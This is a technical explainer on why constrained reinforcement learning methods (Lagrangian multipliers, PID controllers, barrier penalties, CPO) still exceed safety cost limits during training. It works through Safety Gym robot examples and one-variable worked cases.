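# Why constrained reinforcement learning methods still violate safety constraints during training

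## What constrained reinforcement learning promises, and when the promise applies

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward) that measures how well it is doing, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which goes up whenever the agent does something unsafe, and sets a limit on how much cost is acceptable. Its obvious uses are in machines that can do damage, such as robot arms and self-driving cars. Agents that stay within the limit at the end of training often exceed it while they are still learning, partly because most of these methods solve a mathematical problem in which the limit applies to only one policy, or rule for choosing actions.

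### A wheeled robot among hazards

One example is Car, a simulated robot in Safety Gym, a set of test environments that OpenAI released in 2019. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), describes Car as having two independently driven wheels and a free-rolling rear wheel. Its task is to drive to a marked spot on an open floor, and when it arrives, a new goal appears somewhere else. Along the way are hazards, which are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through but should not. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the accompanying paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, gives the scoring. Car earns reward for moving towards the goal and for reaching it, and incurs a cost of 1 for every step in which it does something unsafe. Each episode, or attempt, lasts 1,000 steps and starts with a new random layout, so Car cannot memorise a route.

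The policy is the rule by which Car chooses its actions, here a neural network that turns sensor readings into a probability distribution over actions. In each round of training, Car runs its current policy for a batch of 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes. The algorithm uses this batch to estimate how much reward and how much cost the policy collects in an average episode, and how a small change to the network would alter each. It then makes a small change, which produces a new policy for the next round. Over the 10 million steps that Ray and colleagues used, training produces about 333 policies. Car has to drive with each policy before anyone can measure its cost.

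Constrained methods usually take their policy update from one of two standard algorithms. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) caps the average distance between the old and new policies' action probabilities. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) clips its objective so that moving far from the old policy brings no extra gain. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, still list PPO among the state-of-the-art choices. In their standard form, both algorithms optimize only for reward, and constrained methods add a way to handle cost.

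### The standard problem

The usual model for such a task is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) traces to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function and a distribution of starting states. A CMDP adds a cost function and a cost limit $d$, or several of each.

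Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_C(\pi)$ for its expected total cost. A policy is feasible if $J_C(\pi) \le d$, and strictly feasible if it stays below $d$ with room to spare. The standard problem is to find the best feasible policy:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

For Car, $J_C$ is the average number of unsafe steps in an episode, and Ray and colleagues set $d = 25$. Many theoretical papers use a discounted sum instead, in which later costs count for less. Both are expected-cost constraints, which limit the average over many episodes, so a single episode may go over. Researchers also put limits on the worst episodes or on the probability of an accident, but Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count the expected total as one of the most popular choices.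 They say it is popular because cost then has the same mathematical form as reward, so the two combine easily in one objective.

The condition applies to a single policy $\pi$, with no index for the stage of training, so it doesn't cover the 332 policies that Car drove with earlier. An algorithm that sent Car through hazards for 9.9 million steps and then settled on a feasible policy with the highest possible reward would have solved the problem exactly as written. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the CMDP framework defines which policies are feasible and which is best, but by itself gives no way to attain or evaluate safe exploration.

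### Three promises

Somebody who is about to let a robot like Car loose in a real warehouse might want any of three assurances.

The weakest promise is a final-policy promise, which means that the policy Car keeps after training satisfies the constraints. The standard problem requires only this.

An every-policy promise also covers the policies that Car runs on the way. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, set the two versions side by side and write the stronger one as

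$$\max J(\pi_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_m) \le d \quad \text{for } m = 0, 1, \dots, k,$$

where $m$ counts the updates. Any policy $\pi_m$ over the limit is a training-time violation. The count starts at zero, so the condition includes the untrained network. Whether a network with random weights satisfies it is largely luck, and depends on how far such a network happens to drive the robot. Stooke and colleagues hedge the requirement themselves. They want the agent to obey the limit at each iteration "ideally", and add that practical settings often allow some violation in exchange for reward.

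The strictest is the every-step promise that Car never takes an unsafe step, in training or afterwards. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) require this in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, with planetary rovers in mind, because one mistake can end a rover's mission even if its average safety is good. Their constraint is state-wise, meaning the cost must stay under a threshold at each step with probability 1. Even here the formula contains a single $\pi$, and only the accompanying text extends the requirement to training. They exclude expected-cost problems from their framework because those use a milder notion of safety, and they say that algorithms for those problems usually do badly on safety during learning.

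If Car never takes an unsafe step, every episode has zero cost and every policy is feasible. But a feasible policy can still take unsafe steps, as the arithmetic below shows. The promise of safety at every step may also be impossible to keep. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, a 2020 paper on learning to predict failures, explains that if the only sign of danger is a signal at the moment of failure, an agent that learns purely from its own experience has to fail a few times.

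Most proofs in the field do not guarantee that every policy during training satisfies the constraints. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2023) defines safe exploration by that guarantee and compares seven algorithms by what has been proved about each. For five of them, the proof bounds the violation averaged over all the policies in the run, so individual policies can still be well above the limit. For one, the proof covers the last policy. Only the algorithm that Ni and Kamgarpour analyse themselves is proved to keep every policy feasible, though only with high probability.

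Theorists have a reason to focus on the end of training. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that a robot's owner deploys one policy, not an average of all those that training produced. This focus is reasonable for a robot that learns in a simulator, since simulated collisions hurt nobody and only the finished policy reaches the hardware. Mestres and colleagues, for example, run policies trained in simulation on a humanoid and a small drone, with no further training on the machine. The lack of a guarantee during training matters when the robot learns on physical hardware. Ray and colleagues expected this to become more common, because they thought complex surroundings, especially ones with people in them, would be too hard to simulate well.

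### How many unsafe steps the limit allows

Suppose that an algorithm did keep the every-policy promise. Ten million steps of training make 10,000 episodes. At 25 unsafe steps per episode, Car could on average take

$$10{,}000 \times 25 = 250{,}000$$

unsafe steps without one training-time violation. That is one step in forty. These are steps and not accidents, since a robot that drives slowly across a hazard pays for each step it spends inside. Even so, nobody would accept a figure of that order if the circles on the floor stood for people.

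Ray and colleagues track this quantity through the cost rate, the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps. For Car, the limit corresponds to a cost rate of $25/1{,}000 = 0.025$. They count all cost, including cost within the limit, arguing that equal sums of cost usually mean equal risk.

A cost rate of 0.025 does not show that every policy met the limit, though. If Car averaged 50 unsafe steps per episode for the first half of training and none in the second half, the total would again be 250,000 and the cost rate 0.025, yet about half of the policies would have averaged twice the limit. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run with wild swings in cost can score the same as a steady one. Stooke and colleagues instead add up only the excess over $d$ at each update, which gives zero for the steady run and roughly 4,200 for the uneven one. Both measures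 are useful, because the cost rate tracks how much harm the robot may have done, while the summed excess tracks how far the algorithm went over its limit.

### The 2019 argument for constraints

In 2019, Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration. They argued against using a fixed penalty instead, which for Car would mean training with plain PPO and subtracting the penalty from the reward for each step in a hazard.

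Their first objection is that designers cannot derive the right penalty from a safety requirement. Given a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode, a designer can find out whether the penalty should be 0.3 or 3 only by training. If the penalty is too small, the robot behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. The usable range can be narrow. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalized it for leaving a safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot incurred massive safety costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

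OpenAI's announcement illustrates the same point with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. With a constraint, the designer instead sets an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. This adjustable fine is the Lagrange multiplier, a weight on cost that rises while cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

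Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, have since argued for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning generally. In their example, which concerns network size rather than safety, finding the right penalty took seven full training runs, where a constrained method needs one. They also claim that sometimes no fixed penalty works. One example is minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le \epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The answer is $x = \arcsin \epsilon$. Replacing the constraint with a penalty means minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$ instead. The minimum is then at $\pi/2$ for any $c$ below 1, which violates the constraint, and at 0 for any $c$ above 1, which is needlessly cautious. At $c = 1$ the two endpoints tie, so no value of $c$ gives the right answer.

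How far that applies to Car is less clear. In a CMDP with finitely many states and no restriction on the policy, expected reward and expected cost are both linear in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. Kushwaha and colleagues use this to turn the problem into a linear program. In that setting a correct penalty weight exists, although the best policy at that weight may have to be a mixture. The linearity is lost when the variables are the weights of a neural network. The effort needed to find the penalty weight is therefore a stronger objection than the claim that no correct weight exists, which depends on the case.

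The second objection from 2019 is that even a perfectly chosen penalty describes only the optimal policy, so nothing holds the robot to the safety requirement before it reaches that policy. Ray and colleagues write that both difficulties go away if one formulates safety as a constraint and also satisfies that constraint during exploration. Writing $J_C(\pi) \le d$ in place of a penalty solves the translation problem, because the designer can now state the requirement in its own units. Keeping Car's twelfth policy feasible also requires an algorithm that satisfies the constraint during training, which the formalism does not supply.

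Ray and colleagues also take up an older complaint that somebody has to write the cost function, and a badly written one produces an unsafe agent that meets every limit. They reply that human feedback can teach an agent costs just as it teaches rewards. They also conjecture that a rule such as not striking a person will transfer between tasks better than a reward for assembling a particular product. An error in the cost function is a different failure from a training-time violation, in which the agent exceeds a correctly specified limit.

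Surveys and textbooks still state the broader goal. Kushwaha and colleagues define it as maximising reward "while satisfying safety constraints during training and deployment", and a few pages later give the standard problem, which has a single policy $\pi$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also covers both learning and deploying, and warns that a violation may be unacceptable during training. Papers on particular methods tend to state the limits more directly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020) says existing solvers find a nearly feasible, near-optimal policy but violate constraints in the process. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) says that, with deep networks, it is typically impossible to guarantee that the agent never runs an infeasible policy during training. In November 2026, Mestres and colleagues wrote that the common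 constrained methods, including those that adjust a multiplier, work well in experiments but generally do not guarantee that the constraint holds throughout learning.

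## Analysis of multiplier methods: why the penalty arrives late

Methods that use a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable penalty weight on cost, are perhaps the most common in the field, according to Stooke and colleagues. The multiplier, written λ, normally starts at or near zero, so a robot like Car has to break the limit before it faces much of a penalty.

### The multiplier and its update

The method replaces the constrained problem with a single expression, the Lagrangian:

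$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Suppose an opponent picks λ to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy is feasible, the bracket is zero or negative, so the opponent's best choice is λ = 0 (or any λ, if the bracket is zero), and $L$ equals the reward. If the policy is infeasible, the opponent can raise λ without limit and drive $L$ to minus infinity. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the best feasible policy, which solves the original problem.

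In practice the algorithm takes small steps on both sides. It changes the network's weights in the direction that raises $L$, which means following the gradient of reward minus λ times the gradient of cost. It changes λ in the direction that lowers $L$. The slope of $L$ in λ is $-(J_C - d)$, so a downhill step of size η gives

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\bigr),$$

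where $J_C$ is now the cost measured in the latest batch. The maximum keeps λ from going negative, which would pay the agent for being unsafe.

For Car, the algorithm updates λ once per round, after the robot has driven its batch of episodes, and then trains the next policy with the new λ. If λ starts at zero and the early policies are under the limit, λ stays at zero. The first policy to exceed the limit was therefore trained for reward alone.

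The update also puts a floor under the total amount of violation. One round raises λ by at most η times that round's excess over $d$. If λ starts at $\lambda_0$ and has to reach some value $\lambda^*$ to hold the robot at the limit, the excesses summed over training must come to at least

$$\frac{\lambda^* - \lambda_0}{\eta}.$$

If Car needs λ = 1, and λ starts at 0 with η = 0.01, the sum must reach 100. This happens, for example, after ten policies in a row that each average 10 unsafe steps per episode over the limit. At 30 episodes per policy, that makes 3,000 unsafe steps over the limit.

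### What the convergence proofs cover

There are proofs that multiplier methods reach the best feasible policy under certain assumptions. Stooke and colleagues point out that these proofs rely on λ changing more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has nearly settled into the best response to the current penalty before the penalty changes again. But a slow λ means a small η, and the floor above grows as 1/η, so the condition the proofs rely on also makes violations during training larger.

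Like most proofs in the field, these do not cover the intermediate policies produced during training. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, call this a major drawback of the Lagrangian approach. In their simulated tasks, the Lagrangian method's cost tended to hover around the limit, sometimes exceeding it.

### Policy and multiplier as an oscillator

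The hovering has a mechanical explanation that predates deep reinforcement learning. Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, a paper from 1988, studied neural networks that had to minimise some function $f(x)$ while keeping $g(x) = 0$. They let $x$ and λ change continuously and combined the two equations of motion into one. In the form that Stooke and colleagues use, with α as the rate at which λ changes, it reads

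$$\ddot{x} + A\dot{x} + \alpha\, g(x)\, \nabla g(x) = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g.$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. The middle term is the friction, and the last term is the spring force, which pulls $x$ back towards the constraint. For an agent, $f$ is the negative of reward, $g$ is cost minus the limit, and time is training time.

The rate α appears only in the spring term, so making λ respond faster stiffens the spring without adding friction. Platt and Barr observed that as they strengthened the constraint, $x$ began to swing across it, and with further strengthening it swung faster and took longer to settle. The friction has to come from the curvature of $f$ and $g$. In one of Platt and Barr's examples, recovering a code from a noisy signal, $f$ was linear and so had no curvature, and the swings did not die down at all until an extra penalty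 was added.

The multiplier update is a form of integral control, in which the correction is proportional to the accumulated error, so the correction always lags behind the current error. The multiplier λ rises fastest when cost is furthest over the limit, and it keeps rising until cost returns to the limit. λ is then at its peak, so it pushes cost well below the limit and has to fall a long way before the agent can pursue reward again and cost climbs back. Stooke and colleagues show this pattern in Doggo, a simulated four-legged robot, where cost and λ oscillated a quarter of a cycle apart throughout training.

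### A worked case with one variable

A single number $x$ can stand in for the network's weights. Let the reward be $-(x-2)^2/2$, which is highest at $x = 2$, and let the constraint be $x \le 1$. The best permitted choice is $x = 1$. Reward still pulls upwards there with strength 1, so λ has to be exactly 1 to hold $x$ in place. The equations of motion are

$$\dot{x} = 2 - x - \lambda, \qquad \dot{\lambda} = \alpha (x - 1), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

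starting from $x = 0$ and λ = 0.

While $x$ is below 1, λ stays at zero and $x$ follows $2(1 - e^{-t})$. It reaches the limit at $t = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$, moving at speed 1. From then on the overshoot $y = x - 1$ obeys

$$\ddot{y} + \dot{y} + \alpha y = 0,$$

starting from $y = 0$ and $\dot{y} = 1$. It oscillates if α is above 1/4.

With a slow multiplier, α = 0.01, $x$ does not oscillate, but its overshoot peaks at 0.96, taking it almost to 2, where it would have gone without the constraint. It then falls slowly and is still 0.1 over the limit about 230 units of time after crossing it. It never drops below the limit. The total overshoot over time is 100, exactly the minimum of 1/α, because λ has to rise from 0 to 1 and only overshoot raises it.

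With α = 1, the overshoot peaks at 0.55. By the time $x$ returns to the limit, λ has reached 1.16, which is too high, so $x$ falls to 0.91 and then exceeds the limit again by about 0.015. The accumulated excess is 1.2. Raising α to 100 cuts the first peak to 0.09, but smaller breaches follow, each about three quarters the size of the one before.

A faster multiplier is better in this calculation, which assumes that the algorithm knows the cost exactly at every instant. Car's algorithm instead gets only a noisy average every 30,000 steps.

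### Adding proportional and derivative terms

Stooke and colleagues kept the integral and added the two other standard parts of an industrial controller. Their proportional-integral-derivative (PID) rule computes, in each round,

$$\lambda = \max\bigl(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\bigr).$$

Here $\Delta = J_C - d$ is the current excess. $I$ is the running sum of all past excesses, kept at zero or above. $\partial$ is the rise in cost since an earlier measurement and counts as zero if cost fell. Each of the three constants $K$ sets the strength of one term.

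The integral term is the old multiplier, and the rule reduces to it when $K_P = K_D = 0$. This term is still needed because the other two are zero when cost stays exactly at the limit, leaving only the integral term to balance the incentive to increase reward.

The proportional term responds to the present excess in full, and disappears as soon as the excess does. In the oscillator equation it adds friction. For the worked case with α = 1 and $K_P = 4$, the friction coefficient goes from 1 to 5:

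$$\ddot{y} + 5\dot{y} + y = 0.$$

The proportional term makes the breach shallower but longer. The peak overshoot falls from 0.55 to 0.18 and the oscillation stops. The accumulated excess falls only from 1.2 to 1.0, because the integral term still has to climb to 1 and only excess can raise it.

The derivative term is the only one of the three that can raise λ while cost is still under the limit, because it responds to rising cost. This slows the approach to the limit. In the worked case, adding $K_D = 4$ to the proportional term reduces the speed at which $x$ crosses the limit from 1 to 0.2 and lowers the peak to 0.15. That speed is $1/(1 + K_D)$, which is positive for every finite $K_D$, so no setting prevents the breach.

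The friction result comes from a different version of the rule, which specifies how fast λ changes. Under that version, from the same start, $x$ never crosses the limit. The two versions differ by a constant. Adding up the changes in λ gives the rule above, but with the integral term starting at 4, so the agent begins with a penalty before it has violated the limit. The algorithm in the experiments starts its integral at zero.

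### The 2020 experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested the rule with PPO on four Safety Gym tasks of increasing difficulty. In the simplest, the Point robot had to reach goals with a cost limit of 25. Car, a more complex robot, had to press buttons with a limit of 50. Doggo, which has twelve joints, had one task of each kind, with limits of 50 and 200. All agents started from random weights. The main measure was the agents' summed excess cost, averaged over four runs per setting.

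With the plain multiplier, cost overshot or oscillated and was slow to settle in most of the Safety Gym environments tested. As the oscillator analysis predicts, the size of the swings depended on the integral strength $K_I$. On Doggo's goal task, raising $K_I$ over several powers of ten made the oscillations smaller and quicker until they vanished, but it also reduced reward. At $K_I = 0.1$, the share of the training objective devoted to cost, $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, jumped back and forth between its extremes, so the agent learned almost purely to avoid cost in some rounds and almost purely to earn reward in others. Over 40 million steps, it ended with less reward than agents whose penalty held steady.

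Adding a proportional term improved this trade-off. It lowered the summed excess on all four tasks for every $K_I$ below about 0.1, and on Doggo's goal task it kept reward high over the same range. Above 0.1, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference. On Doggo's button task, a derivative term also removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the rise in cost before it reached the limit. Stooke and colleagues think this slower rise would give anyone monitoring a system time to intervene.

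These results show that the method improves damping. The summed excess is lower than before but still above zero, and the agents still discovered the limit by measuring their own cost. *Simulation experiments: how often agents break the limit while learning*, below, compares PID and plain multipliers on wider benchmarks.

### Noisy measurements of cost

A fast multiplier swings wildly because the measured cost is partly luck. If Car's cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 30, the average of 30 episodes has a standard error of about 5.5. At η = 0.1, chance alone would move λ by around 0.5 in a typical round. At η = 0.001, the effect would be negligible, but so would the response to a real breach. Noise can also hide a breach. A policy whose true average is 30 unsafe steps would average below the limit of 25 in nearly one batch out of five, and λ would go down when it should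 have gone up.

Noise affects the proportional and derivative terms more than the integral term, which averages over the whole past. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the documentation of a successor to Safety Gym, warns that too large a derivative strength makes λ too sensitive to noise. It also warns that too large a proportional strength makes λ oscillate, the problem the proportional term was meant to fix.

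Stooke and colleagues used smoothing to deal with noise. Their proportional term used a running average that kept 95% of its old value in each round, and their derivative term compared costs 15 rounds apart. But smoothing brings back some of the delay. The running average takes about 14 rounds to register half of a sudden jump in cost. At roughly 13,000 steps per round in their experiments, those 14 rounds amount to about 186 episodes of driving.

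Another problem arises when the limit is tight and the first policies are far over it. The integral then grows very quickly, as *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes, and can take a long time to come down. The paper replaces the running sum with a weighted average, so that old breaches fade. The drawback, according to its formula, is that a weighted average settles at the current excess, so if the excess is zero, the integral term fades to zero, and λ with it. Whenever reward still favours unsafe behaviour, the policy must therefore keep breaching the limit slightly to sustain the penalty.

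### Starting with a high penalty

Starting with a large penalty is an obvious way to keep it from arriving late, but Chow and colleagues found the Lagrangian approach sensitive to the starting value. Policy updates become overly conservative if the value is too large, and violations are more pronounced if it is too small. They searched over a grid of starting values, which is reasonable in a simulator. On a physical robot, each value would require another training run, with its own violations.

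The worked example shows why starting λ high delays the violation but doesn't prevent it. The table compares the earlier runs with runs that start λ at 1, the value it will eventually need, and at 5.

| Multiplier rule | Time of first breach | Peak overshoot | Accumulated excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.01, λ starts at 0 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 100 |
| α = 1, λ starts at 0 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 1.2 |
| α = 1, λ starts at 0, proportional term of 4 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 1.0 |
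| α = 1, λ starts at 1 | 1.21 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| α = 1, λ starts at 5 | 3.35 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

When λ starts at 5, $x$ first moves in the wrong direction, down to −1.27, which gives the poor reward expected from an overcautious agent. Because $x$ is below the limit, the update keeps lowering λ. By the time $x$ reaches the limit, λ has dropped to 0.32, and the overshoot is larger than when λ starts at 1. Even starting λ at the right value fails to prevent overshoot, because λ falls to 0.45 before $x$ reaches the limit.

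A multiplier that updates slowly falls less, so with α = 0.01 and a start at 1, the overshoot is only about 0.01. A designer who knew the right penalty in advance could therefore set it, leave it nearly fixed and have almost no violations. But according to the 2019 argument for constraints, designers could not know the right penalty in advance, and the right value also changes during training. Stooke and colleagues observe that the upward pressure on cost shifts as the agent learns to earn reward. A Car that can barely steer gains little by cutting through a hazard. Once it has learned to drive fast towards a goal, it gains a lot, and a penalty that was sufficient earlier in training is too small.

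In the worked case, a new skill might move the best $x$ from 2 to 4 after $x$ and the penalty have settled. The penalty needed to stay at the limit then rises from 1 to 3, and the process repeats at twice the scale. The new overshoot peaks at 1.93 with α = 0.01 and at 1.09 with α = 1, regardless of how safe the agent had been until then.

Part of this problem is that the λ needed to enforce the limit depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the required λ ten times as large. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescale the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient, so that λ = 1 always gives the two equal weight. On the Point goal task, this made training nearly identical across reward scales from 0.1 to 10. The rescaling makes a sensible starting λ easier to choose, but training still has to find the balance that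 a particular task requires.

### Corrections that act at once

Several proposals from 2026 try to make up for the delay by adding a penalty that needs no time to build up. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds a term proportional to the square of the current excess, so the agent trains with λ plus an extra amount that depends on how far over the limit it is now. *CSPO* divides this extra amount by the squared steepness of the cost function, which makes it smaller where a small change to the network alters cost a lot, so that the policy does not overshoot in the other direction.

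The extra term is zero whenever the agent is within the limit. Belouadah and colleagues designed it this way because a penalty that is zero for feasible policies does not change the solution of the original problem. But it also means that the correction begins only after a breach. On three simulated walking and running robots, breaches lasted between 2.3 and 7.5 training epochs on average, depending on the robot and on how steep the cost function was. The reported figure for how often the agent was over the limit excludes the first 30% of training, when an untrained agent usually first reaches the limit.

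The classical version of this idea, the augmented Lagrangian, weights cost by $\max(0, \lambda + \rho(J_C - d))$, where ρ is the strength of the extra penalty. Once λ is positive, this weight becomes active a little below the limit, at a cost of $d - \lambda/\rho$. If λ is still zero, as it is on the first approach, the weight becomes active exactly at the limit. In the worked case with ρ = 4, it gives the same equation as the proportional term and the same peak of 0.18. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a penalty for constraints that must hold at every step. It compensates for the slow multiplier by increasing ρ during training, again in response to measured violations.

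*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate controller, which estimates how training is disturbing the cost and compensates for that disturbance. It also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the agent's current cost and moves gradually towards $d$. An agent that starts over the limit can therefore stay over it for a while, because forcing the cost down abruptly causes swings later. The method reduces violations overall, but with PPO on the CarPush task the agent was still over the limit for 42% of training, compared with 68% for the plain multiplier.

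### Penalties that begin before the limit

*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Lagrangian method as a remedy applied after the violation, and instead uses a logarithmic barrier, which applies a penalty even inside the safe region. The penalty is $-\log(s)/\tau$, where $s = d - J_C$ is the room left under the limit and τ is a constant. Its slope with respect to $J_C$ is $1/(\tau s)$, which is small when there is plenty of room and grows steeply as the room runs out.

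In the worked case with τ = 10, the barrier pushes back with strength 0.1 at the start and with strength 1 at $x = 0.9$, where $x$ slows almost to a stop. It settles at 0.908 without crossing the limit, whereas all the multiplier rules that start from zero crossed it. However, $x$ never reaches 1, the best permitted value. A larger τ narrows this gap, and Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the lost performance that shrinks in the same way, apart from a term for an exploration bonus they add.

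A purely logarithmic penalty is undefined once the agent is over the limit, which a randomly initialised agent may be from the start. Yang and colleagues avoid this by continuing the penalty as a straight line of slope τ when the margin below the limit falls under $1/\tau^2$. Beyond that point it has the same weakness as a fixed penalty, so it cannot keep the agent within the limit if the reward's slope exceeds τ. With τ = 0.5 in the worked case, $x$ settles at 1.5.

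Yang and colleagues tested the barrier method on four simulated robots that had to walk or run under a speed restriction, with cost limits set at half the cost of an unconstrained agent. Its average cost was below the limit on all four. TRPO with a plain multiplier exceeded the limit on three, earned less reward on all four, and was far less consistent between runs. On the HalfCheetah robot, where the limit was 450, its cost was 515 ± 294, compared with 432 ± 16 for the barrier method. On two further tasks, where robots had to circle inside a boundary, they report that the barrier method's cost stayed below the limit throughout learning. This result comes from simulation, though, and the exploration bonus may explain part of it.

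Their theoretical claim is harder to accept as it stands. They claim that the barrier method accumulates less violation than Lagrangian methods, by an amount that grows without bound as training continues. This requires the Lagrangian method's accumulated violation to grow without bound. That can happen if noise or new skills keep pushing the agent over the limit, but in the worked case with α = 1 the total stops at 1.2.

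Interior-point policy optimization, an earlier method that also uses a logarithmic barrier, has done badly too. It was over the limit on three of the four robots in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, and it finished over the limit on eight of nine tasks in those of Belouadah and colleagues. Stooke and colleagues had predicted that it would have trouble with random starting policies and noisy costs, because it typically assumes that the agent already satisfies the constraints. The barrier also relies on an estimate of the new policy's cost. The new policy has not yet run during an update, so the algorithm has to predict its cost from data that the old policy collected. If the prediction is too low, the agent can exceed the limit despite the barrier.

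## Analysis of constrained updates: why a guarantee at every step weakens in practice

A multiplier reacts to cost that the agent has already incurred. Constrained-update methods instead predict the cost of each new policy before the agent runs it, and reject any update whose predicted cost is over the limit. The best known is constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017 with a promise of "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". That is close to the every-policy promise, but the prediction has to come from the previous policy's data, as with the barrier methods.

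### How CPO chooses an update

There is an exact formula for the difference in cost between a new policy $\pi'$ and the current policy $\pi$:

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi'},\, a \sim \pi'}\bigl[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\bigr].$$

Here γ is the discount factor, so a cost $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The cost advantage $A_C^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the extra future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$, compared with $\pi$'s average from that state. The distribution $d^{\pi'}$ describes how often the new policy visits each state, which is unknown until the agent runs that policy. CPO therefore uses a surrogate that replaces $d^{\pi'}$ with $d^{\pi}$, which can be estimated from the batch already collected. The surrogate is accurate for very small changes to the policy.

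CPO looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward under two conditions. The surrogate cost must be at most $d$, and the new policy must lie in a trust region around the old one. As in TRPO, this means that the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the action probabilities have moved, is at most δ. Solving this exactly is impractical for a network with thousands of weights θ, so CPO simplifies it to

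$$\max_{\theta}\; g^{T}(\theta - \theta_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) - d + b^{T}(\theta-\theta_k) \le 0, \quad \tfrac12 (\theta-\theta_k)^{T} H (\theta-\theta_k) \le \delta,$$

where $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of reward and cost, and $H$ describes how strongly the action probabilities respond to the weights. The solution is a step in the direction $H^{-1}(g - \nu b)$. The number ν weights cost against reward, as λ does, but CPO computes it from scratch in every round, at whatever value keeps the predicted cost within the limit. It has no past to catch up with. In the earlier worked case, where $x$ climbs towards 2 and must stay at or below 1, CPO would advance until the limit was within reach and then land exactly on $x = 1$.

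Because the simplified problem is only approximate, CPO follows it with a line search, trying shorter and shorter steps until the estimated surrogate cost and the KL divergence are within their limits. The check reuses the old batch, and Car has not yet driven with the new policy. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, the check therefore tests the step against local approximations.

If the current policy is too far over the limit, no step inside the trust region satisfies the linear constraint. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores reward. This step changes the weights in the direction $-H^{-1}b$, which lowers predicted cost fastest for a given change in the action probabilities. It stops at the edge of the trust region, so its length is proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$.

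Suppose Car starts at 75 unsafe steps per episode with a limit of 25, and each recovery step lowers that number by 5. The first ten policies are then over the limit. If each runs for 30 episodes, together they take 8,250 more unsafe steps than the limit allows.

### The bound on the next policy's cost

Achiam and colleagues prove that if an update solves the surrogate problem exactly, the next policy's cost satisfies

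$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

ε is the largest absolute value, across states, of the expected cost advantage of the new policy's actions. An ε of 1 means that in the worst state, the new choice of action changes expected future cost by one unsafe step, which is not an extreme assumption.

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the permitted excess is

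$$\frac{0.141 \times 0.99 \times 1}{0.0001} \approx 1{,}400.$$

But if the cost of each step is at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, so even a policy that was unsafe at every step would satisfy the bound. The mismatch gets worse as γ approaches 1, because the permitted excess has $(1-\gamma)^2$ in its denominator, while the largest possible cost has only $1-\gamma$.

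| Discount factor γ | Permitted excess (δ = 0.01, ε = 1) | Largest possible discounted cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1,400 | 100 |
| 0.995 | 5,600 | 200 |
| 0.999 | 141,000 | 1,000 |

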